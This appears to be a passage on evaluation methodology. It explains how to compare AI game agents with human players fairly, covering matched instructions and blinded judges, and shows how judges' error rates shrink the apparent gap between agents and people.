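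People and agents should ideally carry out the same instructions, chosen before anyone knows who will receive them. A report should also state what practice, controls, information and time limits each side had. Some differences are unavoidable, since a person cannot unlearn a game after the first attempt. A second human score under easier conditions, such as SIMA 2's human scores without time limits, can show how much a particular difference matters.

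The judges should not know whether they are watching a person or an agent, and they should not have supplied the training labels. Their error rate belongs in the report as well. DeepMind measured it by mixing in recordings whose correct verdicts it already knew, and annotators scored close to 90%, averaged over successes and failures. If they were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, a solver with a true success rate *s* would receive an average score of

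$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.$$

An agent 20 points behind people would then appear only 16 points behind. Judging errors of this kind always make agents and people look more alike, so a small measured gap is weaker evidence of human-level performance than it seems.

A comparison that gives the ratio of an agent's success rate to the human rate should also give both rates and the score of a simple baseline. The Playhouse agent, for example, succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human rate, so readers have to calculate that people succeeded about 96% of the time.
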